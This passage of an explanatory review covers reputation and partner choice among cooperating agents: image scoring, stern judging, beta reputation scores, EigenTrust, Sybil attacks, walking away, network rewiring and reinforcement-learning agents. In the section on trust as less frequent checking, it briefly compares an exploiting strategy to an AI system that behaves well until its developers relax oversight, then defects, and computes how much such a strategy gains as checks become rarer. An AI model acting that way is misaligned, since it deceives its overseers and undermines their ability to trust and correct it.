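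| Rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
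| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% |

The four rules with shares of 0.5% or less all let a bad agent become good by refusing to help another bad one. Defectors do this whenever they meet each other, so they gain good reputations without helping anyone. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and agents using one of these rules, the agents using the rule rated between 31% and 50% of the defectors as good. Agents using judging, by contrast, end up rating everyone as bad and never help, so its 50% share involves no cooperation. L1 and staying produce cooperation, but unconditional helpers gradually replace the agents using these rules, and defectors then take over.

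Consistent standing is the only rule that competes successfully, yet the cooperation rate rarely exceeds 65% even where it is common. A population that uses it always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before it finishes. Hilbe and colleagues also found that rules that differ from it in a single verdict can sometimes invade. The players in their model never discuss what they have seen, so the results apply to agents that judge entirely on their own.

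Image scoring is much less prone to this problem because its verdicts depend only on the act. Two observers who both see an act correctly will agree on the donor, whatever they think of the recipient. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) suggests that image scoring may behave much the same under public and private assessment. The new weakness comes from the remedy for image scoring, which is to consider whether a refusal was fair. An observer then needs an opinion of the agent who was refused, and any error in that opinion carries over into the next verdict.

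### Three ways to limit disagreement

Agents could use graded scores instead of calling each other good or bad after a single act. Suppose an observer rates an agent as bad only if it appears to have wronged someone in at least three of its last five turns. With a 5% misperception rate, an honest agent that everyone else treats as good is wrongly rated bad about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% when a single act decides the rating. But a cheat can wrong a partner in two of every five turns and keep its good rating.

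*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds a similar tradeoff for reputation scores that can take any value. If reputations respond only weakly to behaviour, cooperation is stable only when the benefit of help is larger relative to its cost. The leading eight norms also recover from a disagreement at different speeds, depending mainly on how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one.

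Agents can also consult each other before they judge. If an observer takes the majority view of three independent witnesses who are each wrong 5% of the time, its error rate falls to about 0.7%. The error rate stays at 5% if all three are repeating what one witness told them, because they then all make the same mistake.

Agents can also lie when they gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* treats gossip as a second strategic choice, so each agent needs one policy for acting and another for what to report about others. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misreport those of others. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable, which leaves them with only their own experience.

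The third repair is to restore public assessment by having one observer judge each interaction and publish the verdict. Under stern judging, if this observer also misperceives 5% of interactions, 95% of an honest population is in good standing at any time, and its members receive help 95% of the time. With private records and the same error rate, both figures fall towards 50%. Public verdicts help because an agent that acts on a mistaken one doesn't lose standing for it, so the mistake doesn't spread to other agents' reputations. The misjudged agent, however, gets no help from anyone until it next acts as a donor and the observer judges it correctly.

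Public assessment isn't always better. *We both think you did wrong* describes a rule that is stable under private assessment but not under public assessment. Public assessment also requires a judge whom all the agents accept. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the leading eight as relying on a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) makes the same criticism of the classic models in general, and its language-model agents spread reputations through gossip instead.

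### Scores built from ratings

Online markets usually let customers rate each transaction and combine the ratings into a score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give this a statistical basis. If an agent has received $r$ good ratings and $s$ bad ones, its score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

An agent's reputation score is the expected chance that it will behave well next time, as judged by an observer who initially considered every level of reliability equally likely. Seven good ratings and one bad one give a score of 8/10. A newcomer has a score of 1/2.

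A newcomer therefore starts exactly at the refusal threshold of the running example. Suppose others give it the benefit of the doubt. If its first deal goes well, its score rises to 2/3, and one later failure only brings it back to 1/2. If its first deal fails, its score drops to 1/3 and everyone refuses it. It then gets no more ratings and stays at 1/3, which is another case of self-confirming distrust. If two equally reliable newcomers would each have one success and one failure in their first two deals, the one that fails first is refused, while the other is still accepted.

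The score falls below 1/2 as soon as bad ratings outnumber good ones. This happens to about 5.3% of agents that behave well 95% of the time, usually on the first deal, according to the same random-walk formula used for the simple learner. A threshold of 0.3 would let newcomers survive one early failure but not two, but it would also let every cheat exploit a second partner.

Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, which multiplies old ratings by a number below 1 each time a new rating arrives. This helps an agent that has improved and still has partners, but not one that everybody refuses, because it gets no new ratings and its old failure keeps its full weight. If ratings faded with time instead, the score of an agent excluded after one failure would rise towards 1/2 but never reach it, so a threshold of 1/2 or higher would still keep the agent out. If the threshold were 0.45 and ratings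 lost a tenth of their weight each round, the agent would get another chance after 15 rounds.

### EigenTrust

Simple averages of ratings count every rater equally, including cheats. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give more weight to raters with good reputations. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where users' computers, called peers, send files directly to one another and some users deliberately send fakes.

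Each peer $i$ first subtracts its bad downloads from peer $j$ from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides these numbers by their total, so that it distributes exactly one unit of trust among all the peers it rates. Call the share that $j$ receives $c_{ij}$. The score $t_j$ of peer $j$ is the sum of the shares it receives, each weighted by the score of the peer that gave it:

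$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

The scores appear on both sides of the equation, so the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten repetitions in a test with 1,000 peers. The last term gives a fixed share $a$ of all trust to a few peers that the designers trust in advance, such as the network's founders. The value of $p_j$ is positive for these peers and zero for all others.

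This example shows what the pre-trusted peers do. P is pre-trusted and A is honest, while X and Y are cheats who rate only each other. P gives all its trust to A. A gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to X, which once sent A a good file.

Without the last term, trust flows from A to X at every repetition and never comes back, so X and Y eventually hold all of it. X and Y end up with about 30% if $a$ is 0.1 and about 15% if it is 0.2. Increasing $a$ makes collusion less rewarding but makes everyone's reputation depend more on whom the pre-trusted peers know. If a pre-trusted peer joined the cheats, the last term would help the cheats instead.

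In simulations where 40% of peers belonged to a colluding group that sent only fake files, EigenTrust reduced the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, who sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

Always choosing the partner with the highest score can also shut out honest peers. In a test with 20 peers, all honest, each peer downloaded from the available source with the highest score. One peer gained a small lead, received more requests and therefore more good ratings, and would eventually have supplied almost everything it could. A different peer took the lead in each run, so the lead came from luck. When peers instead chose sources with a probability proportional to their scores, the busiest peer supplied only 8% of downloads.

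Newcomers need a different kind of help, because EigenTrust gives a score of zero both to peers that nobody has tried and to peers that have disappointed everybody. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have peers choose a source with zero trust 10% of the time. This works like the occasional trials of distrusted partners, except that the whole population shares the burden.

### False reports and invented identities

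Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. A cheat can build up a good reputation and then exploit it in a single large deal. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions, so that a hundred trivial sales don't make a seller look trustworthy for an expensive one. They also discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation, and give no weight to ratings from someone who has no good ratings.

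Cheats can get around such defences by behaving well part of the time. In the EigenTrust simulations, colluding peers did the most damage when half of their files were genuine, and 28% of downloads were then fake. In another strategy, some peers acted as spies, sending only genuine files and passing the trust they earned to partners who sent only fakes. The group then needed about 400 genuine uploads to spread 5,000 fakes, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer sent both kinds. The spies were hard to catch because everyone who dealt with them was satisfied.

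Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file. The beta score wouldn't stop it either, since 99 good ratings and one bad one give a score of 0.98. A score that only counts good and bad outcomes is a poor guide when one betrayal can do great harm.

False complaints can be even easier to use than false praise. A single complaint is enough to push a newcomer's beta score below 1/2. An agent with ten good ratings would need eleven complaints to fall that low, but one party could file them all by inventing eleven customers. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Unlike whitewashing, it uses many names at once, to outvote or crowd out honest agents.

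An attacker who uses false identities to spread fake files can also crowd honest newcomers out of EigenTrust's provision for them. Suppose 10 honest newcomers and 990 false identities all have zero trust, and the attacker replaces each false identity after it sends one fake file. Only one download in a thousand then goes to an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers can hardly ever earn a reputation.

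Kamvar and colleagues recommend making identities harder to create, for example by requiring users to solve a puzzle that computers can't. This is a weak barrier if the users are AI agents. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proves that without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one participant creates many identities, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only trusted certification could eliminate them. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers also rely on trusted certification, but somebody has to rule out duplicates, usually by hand, and cancel lost or stolen certificates. That is slow and expensive in a large system, and anyone the certifier wrongly rejects loses access to every partner.

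### What sharing scores trades away

Suppose B always cheats and can deal with 100 partners, all of whom refuse anyone with a beta score below 1/2. If the partners share their ratings, B can betray one of them before the rest refuse it. If each partner relies only on its own experience, B can betray each of the 100 once and collect 3 each time.

Now suppose B is honest and behaves well 95% of the time. With separate records, each partner has about a 5.3% chance of eventually dropping B, so B loses about five partners on average. With a shared score, B has about a 5.3% chance of losing all 100. The average number of lost relationships is the same, but as with a shared predictor, the losses fall on a few agents, who have nobody left to deal with. Since the partners all agree, none has reason to suspect a mistake.

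Agents can keep some of both by blending the shared score with their own experience, as Kamvar and colleagues suggest. Suppose A has had nine good dealings with B, and a rival then files 19 false complaints. B's shared score falls to 10/30, so strangers refuse it. A's own experience gives B a score of 10/11, and an equal blend of the two scores is 0.62, so A keeps dealing with B. If the complaints stop, ten more good ratings from A bring B's shared score back to 1/2. A newcomer that received a single false complaint would have no partner like A to help its score recover.

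## Simulated populations in which agents can leave or cut ties

Theory can show that cooperation would last once a population reaches it, but often can't show whether the population would reach it. Researchers study this with evolutionary simulations, in which each agent follows a fixed rule and the rules that earn higher payoffs spread by imitation or inheritance. Occasionally an agent mutates, which means it switches to a random rule. The agents don't have to reason, so a rule for leaving bad partners spreads only if it earns higher payoffs or by chance.

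A simulation shows what follows from the rules its designers chose, but it can't show that real agents would follow those rules. A small change in the rules can turn a stable population into one that breaks up.

### Walking away

One of the simplest rules for leaving is "walk away", which the psychologist Athena Aktipis tested in a 2004 simulation. Agents move around in space and play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. A walk-away agent always cooperates, and if its partner defects, it moves somewhere else. It can't tell in advance whether its next partner will cheat. Aktipis (2015) reports in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that these agents outperformed every other strategy in the simulation, including tit-for-tat. In *How to Walk Away*, Aktipis adds that they could take over a population of exploiters with fewer initial cooperators than tit-for-tat needed.

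The rule works because pairs of cooperators stay together, while defectors keep losing their partners and spend more time alone. How well it works depends on how hard it is to find a new partner. Aktipis found that defectors did better than cooperators only when searching for a partner carried a small penalty. In the running example, a defector that always found a new cooperator to exploit at once would earn 3 a round. If each search took one round, it would average 1.75, less than the 2 that settled cooperators earn.

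Aktipis (2011), in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?*, applied the rule to groups. Agents left any group in which the share of cooperators was below a threshold. Cooperators had the advantage when thresholds were high, meaning agents tolerated few defectors. In the run that Aktipis describes, the population went from a few small groups to more and larger ones, and agents moved less once cooperation had begun to rise.

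In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) let mobility evolve along with cooperation. Cooperation survived, but defectors could move too and permanently chased the cooperators.

Walking away is riskier when agents make mistakes, because an agent may leave a partner that meant to cooperate. In a simulation from the CoMSES model library (2018), natural selection favours forgiving over leaving under some conditions. The result depends on how often agents make mistakes and how densely they populate the space, since both affect what an agent loses by walking away.

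In the running example, suppose two honest agents each defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, and each leaves as soon as the other defects. They stay together for about ten rounds on average. If finding a new partner then takes one round, each agent earns about 1.8 a round on average, close to the 1.9 it would earn by ignoring mistakes. If finding one takes ten rounds, as it might in a sparse population, the average falls to about 1.2. Agents that forgive lose less in such a population, at least while cheats are rare.

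### How leaving sorts a population

In Aktipis's model, the cost of searching for a partner helps to hold defectors back. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) asked in *Leave and let leave* whether the option to leave could support cooperation without that cost. Their agents either always cooperate or always defect. Each also has one rule for whether to stay after its partner cooperates and another for whether to stay after its partner defects, which makes eight strategies. Leaving is free, every agent without a partner gets a random new one in the next period, and agents know nothing about a new partner's past. The most important strategy, which they call cooperative conditional dissociation, is to always cooperate and to leave if and only if the partner defects.

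The level of cooperation depends on how long agents live. In simulations with 400 agents, cooperation almost disappeared when the average lifetime was 5 periods. With a lifetime of 50, the population reached a high level of cooperation whatever strategy it started with. With a lifetime of 20, it could settle in either state and sometimes switched between them.

One run began with cooperators that never left their partners. Defectors that stayed with their victims soon took over, but they did worse as their victims died out. Cooperators that left defectors then spread, because they escaped exploitation and formed lasting pairs with each other.

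Their formulas for very rare mutations show how free, random matching can produce this result. At a lifetime of 20 periods, 61% of the agents looking for a partner are cooperators, so 37% of new pairs consist of two cooperators. Those pairs last about ten periods, until one partner dies, while all other pairs break up after one period. As a result, 86% of all pairs at any given time are fully cooperative. Defectors make up about 9% of the population but 39% of the agents looking for a partner.

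Leaving protects cooperators, but defectors don't die out, because at these proportions they earn as much on average as cooperators do. Leaving also makes strangers a misleading sample of the population, so an agent that judged the population by the strangers it met would think defectors were about four times as common as they are.

Mutations reduce cooperation but also help a population escape from mutual defection. If 5% of new agents adopt a random strategy, 68% rather than 86% of pairs are fully cooperative in the cooperative state. But at that rate, every population eventually reaches the cooperative state if lifetimes are at least 38 periods. Lower mutation rates require longer lifetimes, because the few cooperators that appear rarely find each other. The minimum is 182 periods at a rate of 1% and more than 1,000 at 0.1%.

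Experiments with people also suggest that cheats can survive alongside cooperators when players can leave. In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, a 2016 experiment, players who could leave cooperated 56% of the time over 60 rounds.

### Leaving compared with retaliating

In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) let 100 players use almost any rule that responds to a partner's past moves, including rules that answer a defection with a defection, which Izquierdo and colleagues' agents couldn't do. They ran the same simulation with and without the option to leave. Leaving again carried no penalty, and players knew nothing about new partners.

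Average cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave their partners than when they could not, although theory suggests that this option should hurt cooperation because a cheat can escape punishment by finding a new partner. The figure depends on the range of payoffs and relationship lengths included, but the option did not lower cooperation for any combination of the two.

According to Graser and colleagues, an agent that retaliates against a defector stays tied to it, and both then earn nothing, while an agent that leaves may find a cooperator. In a population where some agents always defect, agents that leave earn more than similar agents that retaliate, unless defectors are so common that they are already taking over. In that case, an agent does better to stay with a defector and defect in return than to leave and risk being betrayed by a new partner.

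Second, the option to leave helps a population escape universal defection. When everyone defects, agents that defect and then leave earn as much as the others, so they can become common by chance. Agents that defect once, stay and then cooperate with their own kind can invade a population of those that leave, as in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model.

Cooperation still repeatedly collapses and re-forms, whether or not agents can leave. As in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, agents that never punish cheats can spread by chance while everyone cooperates, and defectors then exploit them. These collapses come from too little refusal. However, the agents never make mistakes, so the simulation doesn't measure how many good partnerships would end because agents are quick to leave.

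### Rewiring a network

An agent with many partners can drop one and keep the rest. In 2006 Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts simulated this with agents linked in a network, each of which either cooperated with all its partners or defected on all of them. An agent dissatisfied with a defector could try to replace that link with a link to one of the defector's other partners. If the defector wanted to keep the link, the agent with the higher payoff was more likely to decide whether it stayed. Agents knew how their current partners behaved but not whether a replacement would be better. Replacing a link carried no penalty, and the total number of links stayed the same.

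Whether cooperation survived depended on how fast agents changed their ties compared with how fast they copied each other's strategies. Cooperators took over when the ratio of the first rate to the second was above a critical value, and defectors did well when it was lower.

How quickly agents drop a defector, relative to how often they compare earnings, can affect whether they copy it. Suppose a defector starts with ten cooperative partners and loses one each round, while a cooperator keeps ten cooperative partners and earns 20 per round. The defector earns 30 in the first round, but by the fifth it has six partners left and earns 18. If agents compare earnings from the latest round after two rounds, they will copy the defector, but if they wait until the fifth, the cooperator will be earning more.

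David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis found a similar effect in an online experiment with people, published in 2011. Players could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. Between rounds, the researchers picked some pairs at random, told one player in each pair what the other had done in the last round, and let that player form or cut the link between them. Cooperation persisted when the researchers picked 30% of pairs each round. It declined when they picked only 10%, when the network was fixed, and when they reshuffled it at random.

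The experiment supports the claim that ties must change quickly. Unlike in the simulation, however, players knew how a potential new partner had just behaved, so they could choose whom to approach as well as whom to drop. The sessions were also much too short to show the slow cycles of collapse and recovery that appear in simulations.

### When agents can stay out altogether

In 2002 Christoph Hauert, Silvia De Monte, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund studied agents that could withdraw from a game entirely instead of switching partners. In their public goods game, several players may each pay into a common fund. The fund grows by some factor, and all participants share it equally, including those who paid nothing. Players who stay out receive a small fixed income. Players decide whether to join before they know who else is in their group, so those who stay out refuse everyone rather than particular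 cheats.

Suppose five players are invited to join a game in which contributions to a shared fund are tripled and split equally among those who take part. If all five take part, a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.6 from that contribution, so each player earns more by free-riding. If only two take part, the contributor gets back 1.5 and makes a profit of 0.5.

This leads to a cycle. When most players cooperate, defectors earn more and spread. Once most players defect, those who stay out earn more than those who take part. As more stay out, groups shrink until contributing is profitable again and cooperators return. Dirk Semmann, Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and Manfred Milinski observed similar cycles among students in 2003.

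The option to stay out prevents permanent defection, but it doesn't make anyone better off than being alone. In the basic model, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Let $z$ be the share of players who stay out, $\sigma$ their fixed income and $\bar P$ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

$$\frac{1}{z}\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma - \bar P.$$

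Over a full cycle, $z$ returns to its starting value, so the right-hand side must average zero. Periods of defection therefore cancel the gains from periods of cooperation, and the population earns $\sigma$ on average, the same as if nobody ever took part.

The two-player donation game lacks the group-size effect that restarts cooperation. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so cooperators always lose ground to defectors. Once defectors outnumber cooperators by more than five to one, agents that refuse everybody earn the most. Without mutations, the population ends up refusing every game, and each agent earns 0.5. Cooperation can then restart from a few cooperators, but they gain ground on the agents that refuse only as long as they outnumber the defectors.

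### Prosperous networks that collapse

A network can also break up without anyone refusing a partner. In 2012 Matteo Cavaliere and colleagues simulated a network in which newcomers keep arriving and existing agents leave at random. Each newcomer picks a role model, usually one with a high payoff, and copies its strategy. It may also link to the role model and some of the role model's partners. The newcomer gives up no payoff to make these links, and existing agents can't refuse them.

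Cooperators build dense, prosperous networks under this rule, because well-connected cooperators earn the most and attract the most newcomers. But a newcomer that becomes a defector by mutation gets access to the same partners and earns more than the cooperators around it, so later newcomers copy it. Once defectors dominate, connections no longer bring in much income, newcomers have little reason to choose well-connected role models, and the network breaks into pieces. A few cooperators can then start rebuilding it.

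Cavaliere and colleagues conclude that prosperity and instability go together, because the links that make cooperation profitable also make it easy for defectors to spread. Turning away some newcomers might slow the collapse, but agents in the model can't do this. A population in the model can fragment because its members accept partners too readily, so counting broken ties isn't enough to tell whether distrust was the cause.

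### When reputation divides a population

In the models described so far, agents judge partners mainly by their own experience. In 2019, Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu found that choosing partners by reputation can first raise cooperation and then polarise a population into groups. Being selective protects cooperators from exploitation, but it can also limit their cooperation to their own group.

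Under stern judging, the strict reputation rule that condemns anyone who helps a bad agent, such a division can last even if no agent cheats. Suppose ten honest agents have split into two groups of five, perhaps after a few misunderstandings, and each group rates its own members as good and the others as bad. If agent A refuses to help an outsider, its own group approves because it believes the outsider is bad. The other group believes A has wronged someone good, which confirms its low opinion of A. If A helps the outsider instead, the other group approves, but the four other members of A's group condemn A for helping someone bad and may stop cooperating with it.

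*The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, a 2015 simulation study, suggests that contact between groups can prevent hostility toward outsiders. Some of its agents judged others as individuals, while the rest treated all members of a group alike. When agents couldn't move, about 75% of them judged by group, mostly cooperating with insiders and defecting against outsiders. With even a little mobility, about 80% judged others as individuals, and most of these played tit-for-tat.

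The reason is that agents that stay put mainly meet their own group, so they lose little by being hostile to outsiders. Agents that move meet outsiders more often and can't rely on insiders for most of their income. In this simulation, hostile agents defect on outsiders but cannot refuse to interact with them. If they could refuse, groups might remain divided even when their members met often, because agents that refuse an interaction don't learn how the other side would have behaved.

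### Trust as less frequent checking

In the simulations so far, agents learn for free whether a partner cooperated. In practice, checking may take time or money, as when a buyer has to establish whether goods are genuine. Perret and colleagues therefore charge their simulated agents for every check, extending a 2021 model by The Anh Han, Cedric Perret and Simon Powers. Agents know nothing about their partners when they meet and cannot leave them, so the simulation isolates the effect of trusting within a relationship.

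A trusting agent starts with tit-for-tat and checks its partner every round. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates without checking, except for random checks in one round out of four. If a check reveals a defection, the agent goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

Agents can gain a lot by checking on their partners less often. Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 point a round, and each check subtracts 0.25 points. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players check every round, so each averages 0.75 points a round. Two trusting agents check less often and average about 0.93 each.

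An agent can try to exploit a trusting partner by cooperating until the partner stops checking every round and then defecting. Perret and colleagues include this strategy and compare it to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. If the trusting agent checks in one round out of four, the exploiter gets away with about four defections. If each defection yields 2, the exploiter earns about 10 over the whole game, far less than the 46 that a trusting agent earns with another trusting agent. If the trusting agent checks only once in 25 rounds, the exploiter gets away with about 21 defections and earns about 45, compared with 49 for a trusting agent paired with another.

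In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting agents were the most common type when checking reduced an agent's payoff moderately. When checking reduced it a lot, constant defectors became the most common, but adding the trusting and exploiting strategies still raised cooperation. In stag hunts, these strategies had little effect as long as no agent made mistakes. Agents that always cooperated took over instead, because they never lost any payoff to checking.

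Mistakes made trust more useful. A trusting agent misses a partner's mistake in any round it doesn't check, whereas one mistake can set off repeated retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when agents made mistakes in 2–3% of rounds. When agents made mistakes, trust also helped in stag hunts. Constant defectors displaced some trusting agents as the error rate rose, but trusting agents remained fairly common even at 5%.

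Checking less often also reduces mistaken refusals. If the two honest agents that each defect by mistake in 5% of rounds checked on each other in only one round in four, they would stay together for about 40 rounds instead of ten. But a cheat could then betray each victim about four times, rather than once, before the victim left.

The best amount of checking depends on the temptation to cheat. Checking only once in 25 rounds raised cooperation in the milder games but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma. Perret and colleagues fixed the checking rates in advance, so the simulation doesn't show which rates would evolve. Their agents also never regain trust after losing it. Some evidence suggests that people behave like the trusting agents. In an experiment Perret and colleagues cite, trust-game players checked less in later rounds and when they had to pay for information.

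### Who gets a new partner

Leaving can strengthen a population or break it up. In *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks*, Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni (2010) based their simulated agents on 108 students who played ten rounds of an investment game, similar to the trust game, with a new random partner each round. They estimated how much each student tended to send, how they responded to gains and losses, and what share they returned.

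Agents with these habits played in several kinds of fixed network, and the amounts they sent and returned hardly changed. The researchers then let agents break a link whenever a partner returned less than in the previous round. Under one rule, agents got a new link only when they had none left. Under the other, each break gave a new link to one of the two former partners, chosen at random. The table gives the average amounts sent and returned in rounds 21 to 30, except for random pairs, where the averages cover all 30 rounds.

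| How agents replaced broken links | Links per agent at the start | Sent | Returned | Network at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random pairs every round | 1 | 3.56 | 2.76 | None |
| Only agents with no links left got a new one | 1 | 3.68 | 2.96 | Small groups of 2 to 8 |
| Only agents with no links left got a new one | 103 | 3.68 | 2.97 | Small groups of 2 to 8 |
| One former partner always got a new link | 1 | 4.63 | 5.58 | A large cluster and many isolated agents |
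| One former partner always got a new link | 10 | 4.49 | 5.02 | Nobody isolated |

The network in the third row fragmented. The 104 agents began linked to everyone else and ended with fewer than two links each on average. Trustworthy agents did well at first because they kept their partners longer, but they lost this advantage once few links remained. When agents replaced every broken link, trustworthy agents gained more partners and earned more than the others.

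The averages in the last two rows are higher mainly because reliable agents took part in more of the games. Each agent returned the same share throughout. The students never chose their partners, and Boero and colleagues invented the rules for breaking and replacing links, so the simulation shows what such rules would do rather than what people would do with the same freedom.

For partner choice to raise cooperation, agents also need to be able to replace one link without losing others. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a 2015 experiment, people could change partners only by moving to a different place. This didn't raise cooperation, mainly because players couldn't make or break each link independently. A player who moved away from a defector might also have to leave cooperative neighbours behind.

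The simulations in which leaving works best therefore assume that agents can replace a lost partner without giving up their other partners, that they do so before other agents copy the cheats, and that agents don't get a bad reputation when a partner leaves them. Most also assume that only cheats defect, so cooperators never leave each other by mistake.

Boero and colleagues' agents can make this kind of mistake because a partner's return depends partly on how much it receives. Suppose B always returns a fifth of everything it has, including its own endowment of 10. If A sends 5, B receives triple that amount, 15, and returns 5 of its 25. If A then becomes more cautious and sends 4, B receives 12 and returns 4.4 of its 22. A sees a smaller return and breaks the link, even though B still returns a fifth of what it has.

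## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Agents in evolutionary simulations inherit or copy their rules, whereas a reinforcement learning agent develops its own by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. If such an agent learns to avoid cheats, it does so because avoiding them increased its reward, without anyone programming the behaviour. These experiments can show that selfish learning is enough to produce a behaviour in a particular game. They are weaker evidence about other games, because changing a single training setting sometimes reverses the result.

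### Why selfish learners defect

Suppose A and B learn by playing the donation game with each other. Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so training makes A more likely to defect. The same happens to B. A might learn to cooperate if it could detect that its defections make B less cooperative later. But B learns slowly, and A's record of its own moves and rewards barely shows this effect.

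If agents can change partners, an agent that defects can immediately lose a good partner. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, work out when this is enough to support cooperation. Each agent in their model has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after each episode of a few rounds. Under the out-for-tat rule, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise each gets a random new partner.

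Take an episode of two rounds. Let $\mu$ be the average probability of cooperating in the population and $V$ the variance of those probabilities, which measures how much agents differ. If an agent cooperates in the first round, a partner that cooperates with probability $y$ stays with probability $y$, so the partners it keeps are better than average. Its partner in the second round cooperates with probability

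$$E[\,y \cdot y + (1-y)\mu\,] = \mu + V.$$

If the agent defects, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability $\mu$. Cooperating therefore costs $c$ in each of the two rounds and brings in an extra $bV$ in the second. On average, training makes agents more cooperative if

$$bV > 2c.$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, the variance in agents' probability of cooperating has to exceed about 0.067 for cooperation to grow. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and they all learn to defect, because a new partner is as good as the old one. If half of them cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16 and cooperation grows. With $c = 1$, as in the running example, no population is varied enough in two rounds, since the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25. Longer episodes lower the variance needed because a good partner is then worth more.

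Russell and colleagues prove that agents drift to defection if they always keep their partners or always switch. The result for fixed partners depends on the agents having no memory, so they can't retaliate. Surprisingly, the reverse of out-for-tat works just as well over two rounds. Under this reversed rule, a pair stays together only if both defected, so a defector risks being stuck with another defector.

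In simulations with 1,000 agents, both rules split the population into one cluster that nearly always cooperated and another that nearly always defected. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts an agent's behaviour. When all agents started at 50%, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative cluster, because chance experiences then made the agents differ.

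### Learning whom to choose

In the standard early experiment, agents learned both whom to play with and how to play. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let each agent pick a partner every round after seeing only what every other agent had done in its last game. The picked agent couldn't refuse. One neural network chose the partner and another chose whether to cooperate. With random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With a choice of partner, they went through four phases:

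1. At first they chose partners badly, so cooperating brought no future benefit and nearly all of them defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more and more agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Exploitation paid less and mutual cooperation grew.
4. After about 15,000 episodes most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played a form of tit-for-tat.

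This tit-for-tat copies what the partner last did to anybody, so it is close to image scoring and has the same flaw. An agent that punished a defector had a defection on its record in the next round, and others were less likely to choose it. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most because they kept clean records while others punished defectors.

The outcome depended on the exploration rate, the share of moves that agents make at random to find out what happens. When agents explored more, they passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. When they explored too little, they didn't reach the cooperative phase even with twice as many episodes. The payoffs may also matter. No game had a payoff below 0, so agents lost nothing when a cheat chose them and would have gained little from a right to refuse.

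*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), a follow-up with 32 agents, used payoffs under which cheated agents do lose. It also varied what agents knew about each other. When agents saw a partner's last five or ten moves instead of only the last one, cooperation took longer to spread but ended at a similar level. The longer record also helped defectors, because it let them choose victims that always cooperate over ones that retaliate.

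Telling agents who their partner was did more harm. When they saw a partner's identity and only its last move, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When they saw its last five or ten moves, the figure rose back above 50%. Son and colleagues explain why recognising a partner hurt cooperation, when in theory it should help, by how much defectors and cooperators each have to learn. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it plays mainly with the one agent it picks and only has to learn to defect against that agent. Many agents choose to play with a cooperator, and it has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it.

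Agents also played the game on fixed networks, where they met random neighbours and couldn't choose their partners. When each pair had more than a 20% chance of being linked, every agent ended up defecting in most of the random networks. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same retaliator several times in a row, so it has little chance to learn that defection provokes retaliation. Cooperation did better in sparser networks, but at least four fifths of the pairs in those networks could never play each other.

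### Learning when to cut a tie

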